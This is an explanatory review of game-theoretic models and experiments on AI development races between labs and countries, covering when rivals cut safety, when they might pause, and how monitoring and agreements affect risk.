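### The beliefs behind the dilemma

The three examples differ only in how bad it is to lose and how dangerous it is to race. With the original risks of 10% and 30%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma when second place is worth less than about 64. Between 64 and 80 they are playing chicken, and above 80 each prefers to pace no matter what the other does.

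According to the lead-or-ruin claim, coming second is worth nothing or almost nothing. A lab that believes this will race if its rival is racing, at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because even a tiny chance of winning is better than coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which countries see coming second as an infinite loss and rationally dismantle their safety measures.

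The dilemma requires a lab to want to race even against a rival that is holding back, so believing that losing means ruin is not quite enough to create it. If second place is worth nothing, a lab will want to race against such a rival as long as the risk from racing alone is below 50%. A mild dilemma can arise even when losing is bearable, if labs believe the risk is low. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 70, and the risk is 1% if one lab races and 3% if both do. Racing then beats holding back by 99 to 85 if the rival holds back, and by about 82 to 69 if the rival races. These beliefs need not be true, since labs act on the payoffs they expect.

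Abraham and colleagues put the trade-off into one condition. Two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the payoff for being first, B is the payoff for being second, c is the shared cost of reckless development, and x is the chance that a cautious country beats a reckless one. The left side is what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival, before subtracting c. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 20%, that gain is 30. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 20, and in an assurance game if c is 40.

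Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar method in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, which are 3 for each country if both hold back, 2 for each if both race, 4 for a lone racer and 0 for the country it beats. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. The dilemma remains, because a country facing a racer still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It ends only when they also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because they doubt that winning brings lasting dominance. A country then gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. They admit that their numbers may understate the danger, since extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a country would do better to hold back even against a racer.

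These examples treat the competitors as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, allow one country to be ahead. Each country either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest where small leads usually decide the winner, their formulas imply that a race is the only stable outcome for two equal countries if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the countries are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 times both pause.

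A large lead can give the two countries different incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same speed, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best by pausing, because extra speed would gain it little. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races despite the leader's restraint.

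The heads of two labs have hinted at which game they think they are in. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men. Hassabis's answer fits an assurance game, in which a lab slows down once it trusts the others to do the same. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab would keep racing even if it trusted the others to slow down. Both remarks are weak evidence, since executives have reason to sound cooperative in public.

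### How much safety a team gives up

Real labs can choose how much care to take, rather than just picking between two fixed speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, and much of the later work extends or disputes this model.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

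A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity 1 is the strongest form of the claim that a developer must lead or be destroyed. In the earlier examples, enmity is 1 when second place is worth 0 out of 100, and 0.3 when it is worth 70.

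The limit μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. The least careful team has a big advantage when μ is small, because the teams are nearly level.

In one scenario, two teams have enmity 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

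If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, it gains a head start of 0.1. It then loses only if the other team's capability is more than 0.1 higher, which happens 40.5% of the time. It wins the other 59.5% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so complete safety is not stable.

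Both teams keep cutting safety. If both are at 0.8, each expects 0.40, and a team that drops to 0.7 expects about 0.42. Neither team gains by cutting further once both reach 0.5. Each then expects 0.25, and would expect about 0.24 if it moved to either 0.4 or 0.6. By this point the teams have halved their own prospects, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

A general formula comes from comparing the benefit and the cost of a very small cut in safety, ε, when there are n teams, all with safety level s. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team values having built it by e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

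s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Halving enmity to 0.5 in the two-team example raises s to 1 and removes the danger. Going from two teams to five at enmity 1 lowers s to 0.2 and raises the probability of disaster to 80%.

Adding teams raises the danger because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, but cutting safety still improves a team's chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. The teams are also worse off than if all of them were completely safe. A payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, implies that each of the five has an expected payoff of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

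### The danger of knowing your rivals

The danger can also rise when teams know more about each other. Suppose that everyone's capability is public, the most capable team leads the runner-up by 0.3, and enmity is 1, which means each team values a rival's success at nothing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.5. The runner-up would do so, because it would prefer an AI with almost an even chance of working to a rival's success. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, because the runner-up would then have to abandon all precautions to catch up, which would make disaster certain.

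The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.05 means a 95% chance of disaster. The danger is therefore greatest when two teams know they are almost level.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take risks, but they win only if all the others are weak too. The table shows the probability of disaster in a race with μ = 2, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

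| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second. Adding teams generally raises the danger, but if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams slightly lower it, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

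Frontier labs seem close to the worst case, since they are often within weeks of each other and published test results show it. But the model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a small lead improves a country's chances without guaranteeing victory. In that version, public knowledge of each country's position is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge makes the race safer, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that are close gain little by cutting corners.

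Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how much a lead of a few weeks matters. Such a lead seems to have mattered fairly little so far, but recursive self-improvement could change that.

### Two rivals or many

Later models give different results on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race is often most dangerous with two developers. In the model, developers decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the loosest restrictions any developer chooses determine the chance of catastrophe. With more competitors, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins. The benefit of doing so is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N developers, which falls from 0.25 with two to 0.16 with five.

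In the same model, a developer that is stricter than its least careful rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. Every developer therefore ends up with the same restrictions, and how loose they are depends on the developer that most wants to win. If a small advantage is decisive enough, all of them drop their restrictions entirely, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they value victory.

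A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

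Both models imply that a single developer would be more careful than two rivals. They have opposite implications for whether five labs should merge into two, and the right choice depends on whether what labs trade for speed is better described as resources or restrictions.

The 2026 model gives more reason for hope about a lab that slows down first. If one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down somewhat too, and all of them may end up better off. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma because firms can adjust their speed by degrees, so a rival that would never stop might still slow down a little when it has less to fear. But a lab that can quietly speed up again will find it hard to make a convincing commitment.

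### What one-shot models leave out

None of these percentages is a forecast. Nobody can measure μ or enmity for real labs, and safety does not always slow development. Abraham and colleagues point out that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which would delay the country that hurried. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one lab thinks it is in an assurance game and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the first may trust the second and lose.

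The models also treat each competitor as one person with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues note that leaders with their own contests to win, such as the next election, may choose policies that are bad for their country in the long run. Similarly, a lab's investors, managers and researchers may disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

In many of these models, the contest ends when someone wins, so only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a careless loser could still cause a catastrophe a few weeks later.

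One-shot models also assume that each lab chooses once and cannot react to the other, but real labs watch each other's releases and change their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that reacting in this way can sometimes make restraint possible.

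## When would rival labs hold back without being forced?

A lab that can watch its rivals can hold back for as long as they do, and start racing if they start. Researchers have recently built several models to find out when this or some other self-interested reason would be enough to slow a race. The models give different results on whether a high risk of catastrophe makes rivals hold back, because they differ in a few assumptions that are easy to miss.

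### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. This threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing and which the firms cannot change.

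The danger depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) is further danger that can grow with distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0

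A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two firms start level at the threshold. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, which rises at half of racing speed. A year of racing multiplies a firm's own profit by about 1.22 (α = 0.2) and its rival's by about 0.90 (β = 0.1). Firms discount future profit at 20% a year. The table shows the profit each firm can expect, measured in years of its current profit.

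| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both keep to the threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3% a year** | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing |
| **8% a year** | 5.6 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| **12% a year** | 4.5 | 6.7 | Pacing |

At 3%, both firms prefer to race, so neither would keep a promise to pace. At 8%, both would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. At 12%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is no longer stable.

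The general cutoffs come from comparing the extra profit growth from racing with the hazard, λ. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 percentage points a year in the example. Permanent pacing is impossible if the hazard is lower than that. A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α or 10 points a year, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader slows down even if its rival doesn't. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. When the danger grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally costly.

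In the middle range, the firms can enforce pacing themselves. Each keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

A higher β means that falling behind hurts more, as the lead-or-ruin claim supposes. It lowers the first cutoff but doesn't change the second. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.18, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 1% a year instead of 5%. Fierce competition makes a mutual race less rewarding, so the firms have more to gain from a truce. But they are no more likely to reach one, because racing remains stable up to a hazard of 10% a year.

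Restraint also has to begin early enough, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause and the firms give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up. With a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms will wait if catching up takes less than about 19 months, and otherwise they race. Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers both hazard cutoffs. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and a hazard of 8% would rule out all-out racing.

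The firms in this model care only about profit, so the most they can lose in a disaster is their future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. On the other hand, the model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real labs disagree about how dangerous their current models are.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

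Because labs keep their newest models private for some time before release, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer lag means a larger lead.

In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest lag it can survive is more than five years at a hazard of 8%, but only about eight months at 5.5%, just above the first cutoff. Secrecy undermines pacing most where firms have only a little to gain from it. Above the second cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But when progress is hidden, racing can also be stable at every level of risk.

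Labs that want to hold back may therefore benefit from showing each other what they have in-house. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who follow a lab's internal research, and give the evaluation group METR as an example.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, gives more detail on trust. It assumes that each firm develops at a constant speed until it stops for good. Danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. Each firm can safely stop there because it knows that its rival will see it stop and will stop too.

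If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, one stable outcome is that both race until disaster. If detection is faster but imperfect, each firm would prefer to stop after confirming that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm suspects its rival might be the type that never stops. When trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

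A modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than no improvement. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof, so one that would have stopped first may wait for its rival to stop instead. Even faster monitoring restores the incentive to stop, because the rival will respond almost immediately.

### How much faster do three labs race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It uses 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and safety knowledge accumulates.

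The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win it if it finishes earlier. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

In Gan's model, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs as a group would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model therefore shows how much more slowly labs in such a race would want to go if they acted together, but it is not evidence that a real takeoff would last 18 months or be that dangerous.

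The labs' choice depends on how much one more month of delay would lower the total hazard. A common rule accepts another month if this reduction is at least r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure under the common rule.

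Two forces create this difference. One is the contest, in which a month of delay reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize. The other is the hazard externality, meaning that each lab counts only its own third of the danger it creates. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both forces (racing)** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
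| **Contest only** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Neither (common rule)** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing is riskier than the common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each ignores two-thirds of the danger (the hazard externality). Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44%, and the hazard externality for the larger share.

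The 69-month result depends on delay making AI much safer. In the model, safety research does not speed up as total computing power grows, and half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing power. If the labs learned nothing by waiting, they would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. A month of calendar time might also matter less if AI did most of the safety research. A common rule that cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power would be close to a ban. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

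### One careful lab, or more labs

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. A promise by all three to keep that pace would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' speed almost unchanged. If the prize were smaller compared with what labs keep whether or not they win, the others would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that a convincing commitment by one firm would slow its rivals. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of their work, a government project designed to put safety first could also slow private labs.

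In both models, a race becomes more dangerous as competitors join, though in Gan's each new lab brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool. The chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. It reaches 81% with four, because all four put everything except their safety budget into research. When Gan instead assumes that each new lab adds its own danger, labs sometimes race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

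Limiting the number of labs and limiting their resources can have opposite effects. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few enough firms for AGI to be a good bet, extra resources also make it safer, because firms can do more safety work. But extra resources raise the danger when there are so many firms that they race for a bad bet. Rationing chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three labs. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda, a co-author, as favoring both fewer competitors and more support for those that remain.

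### Open research and the White House Accord

Gan finds that labs would slow down without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so each lab would bear the full danger its work adds, which removes the hazard externality. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

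Real publication would fall short of the ideal of sharing every finding as it is made. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some findings private has a reason to race on those. Releasing a finished AI model for download also reveals much less than publishing every finding. Foreign labs can read what domestic labs publish. The theoretical model includes only the danger that AI escapes control, so it leaves out people who might use published findings to cause harm.

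Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The agreement provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, a lab under the Accord still gains just as much from finishing earlier, so the race does not slow.

Audits might still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, taking it from customers. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. If safety research became a quarter more productive, labs would also speed up because the danger was lower, losing about a quarter of the improvement.

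Even on these results, the Accord's audits could be useful, since a 21-point fall in risk would be a large gain. Gan did not model how well auditors do their work, or whether they could persuade a lab to delay a dangerous system. Labs in the model also choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they cannot keep each other to a slower pace by punishing a rival that speeds up, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do.

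### Two countries and four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues ask when two countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. They model the choice as a one-shot game in which losing control can be far worse than losing the race. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and its AI is safe if it does. Based on expert surveys, they assume a 15% risk of losing control if the winner is a country that races.

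The outcome depends on the capability gap between the countries, the winner's advantage W, the harm C from losing control, and the uncertainty σ about whether a lead will decide the race. W runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

A country pauses against a pausing rival if C is at least

(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × ℓ − 1

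Here ℓ is the country's chance of losing when both move at the same speed. Against a racing rival, the requirement is

(0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × ℓ − 1

Four outcomes are possible. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause, and in "Preemption" both race. "Trust" is the assurance game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it. The table gives the values of C that produce each outcome when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

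| | Equal countries | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Subversion** | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A large lead can therefore help or hurt the chances of a mutual pause. If C is 3, equal countries could both pause by trusting each other, but a large lead rules this out. If C is 5, unequal countries both pause without needing any trust, while equal countries still need it.

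A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, equal countries can both pause once C reaches 0.8, and they pause even without trust once C exceeds 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, has a larger effect, with thresholds of 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then adds less to a country's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always wins in their formulas, so σ works more like luck.

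Their forecast is less certain than their mathematics. They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These show that many people take the danger seriously. But a leader also has to fear losing control more than defeat, and Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests that at least one senior official does not.

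*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have agreed to pause. Each can secretly resume, and the other must notice in time to respond. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months.

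As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the monitoring in Gan's example costs more than the agreement is worth. If it cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to one. Joint safety research during the pause would extend it to about 25 months. These figures depend on the same kind of scenario assumptions as Gan's model of the labs, and racing remains a stable outcome throughout.

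### When catastrophe does not deter

David Tan reached a much bleaker result in December 2025. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two countries are close to deploying AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. The AI works safely with probability π. If it does, it is worth V in total, of which the country that deploys second gets a share S. If it fails, both countries suffer a loss of D. Deploying costs I. The average payoffs are

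Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so this loss doesn't affect its choice. It prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, D is 200, I is 10, the AI has an even chance of working, and the follower gets nothing. The leader's expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the follower's is −100. Each country would rather lead, although leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had deployed. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, and leading is still better by 40.

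Tan calls the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example it covers every V from 20 to 220. Raising D to 400 extends it to 420, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the fear of destruction restrains it.

The careful developer's argument makes matters worse in this model. Suppose each country thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of working and its rival's has a 50% chance. With D at 200, this belief adds 20 to what each country expects to gain by going first. This reason to hurry gets stronger the more a developer fears catastrophe.

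Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require a developer to deposit money before deployment and keep it if the developer deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would face this cost, so the cost would not cancel out. To match the full harm to society, the deposit would have to be twice D, which is impossible for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. Rivals could also agree to share the winnings. If each got half, neither would gain by going first. Tan expects monitoring alone to calm the early part of a race but not the end, when a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system.

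### Why the models disagree about high risk

The main difference is what happens if one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI instead, so holding back does not prevent the danger. In the example, a country chooses between payoffs of −60 and −100. If both could wait, each would get 0, but Tan assumes the race is already under way and leaves that option out.

Holding back does reduce the danger in the other models. When the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* returns to the safety threshold, the danger disappears until its rival passes the threshold. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses may still win, and its victory would be safe. A larger C therefore makes pausing more attractive, whereas a larger D in Tan's model has no effect.

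High risk means a worse catastrophe in Tan's result, but a more likely one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A more likely catastrophe discourages deployment in Tan's model too, because the leader is less likely to get the prize. If the chance that the AI works drops from 50% to 10%, the prize value needed to trigger deployment rises from 20 to 100. Likelihood therefore matters in both models, though Tan's countries still deploy at very poor odds if the prize is large enough.

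Today's frontier labs partly match both models. Several are within weeks of one another in capability, so if the leader slowed down alone, it would delay the most advanced AI only briefly, much as Tan assumes. But the labs have not reached the final decision he describes, and they can still respond to each other many times before they do. If they could see each other's internal progress, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* for stopping together would apply to more than two firms, but it fails if even one cannot be trusted to stop.

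## Does competition make developers less careful?

Most formal models of a race assume that a developer will give up some safety to get ahead of a rival. Experiments can test whether people do this when their own money depends on it. Developers' policies and conduct can show whether companies do it too, but rarely why.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split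 the prize.

Players also earned a few points in each round. The table shows one player's earnings.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development brought more points and faster progress, but a player who won or tied, unlike one who lost, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

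These rules make a small risk very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. Two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize, has a 6.7% chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 points. But if both choose unsafe every time, they tie and can expect only 27 points each. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each player gains by being slightly less careful than the other, but both suffer if they keep taking more risk to get ahead.

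The researchers recruited 471 people, mostly in their twenties or thirties. The main analysis covers 338 of them, because most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The table shows how often these 338 players chose unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered a prediction, before collecting any data, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. The two groups behaved almost identically, differing by 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their model predicted. That group chose unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of its members came from South Africa,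 compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the gap was not statistically significant in a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

A second registered prediction also failed. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a 50-50 chance of 2 or 70. Their picks did not predict who would develop unsafely.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to choose unsafe more often later.

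The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, with the usual cutoff of 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had not registered it in advance, and looked for it after their main predictions failed. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, but that difference was not significant either.

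Unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders in any round include many people who were taking risks all along. This could hide a tendency to take more risks when behind. An experiment could isolate the effect of being ahead or behind by giving some players a random head start.

A bigger limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. The experiment shows how people behave during a race, but not whether they would have been more careful without a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, or races with larger and smaller prizes.

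### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Five were small, fast versions such as GPT-5-nano, so the results are weaker evidence about the most capable systems. The table shows how often each model chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds.

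| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than most of the models. The researchers sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among the human players, but only two in Claude Opus 5's games.

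Opus 5's choices also changed far more with the level of risk than people's did. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when the risk was high. This would be a good policy for a player facing a copy of itself. Two players who always make the same choice do slightly better with unsafe development at 10% (61 points each instead of 59 in a nine-round race) and far worse at 60% or 90%. The experiment does not show whether Opus 5's choices came from such a calculation.

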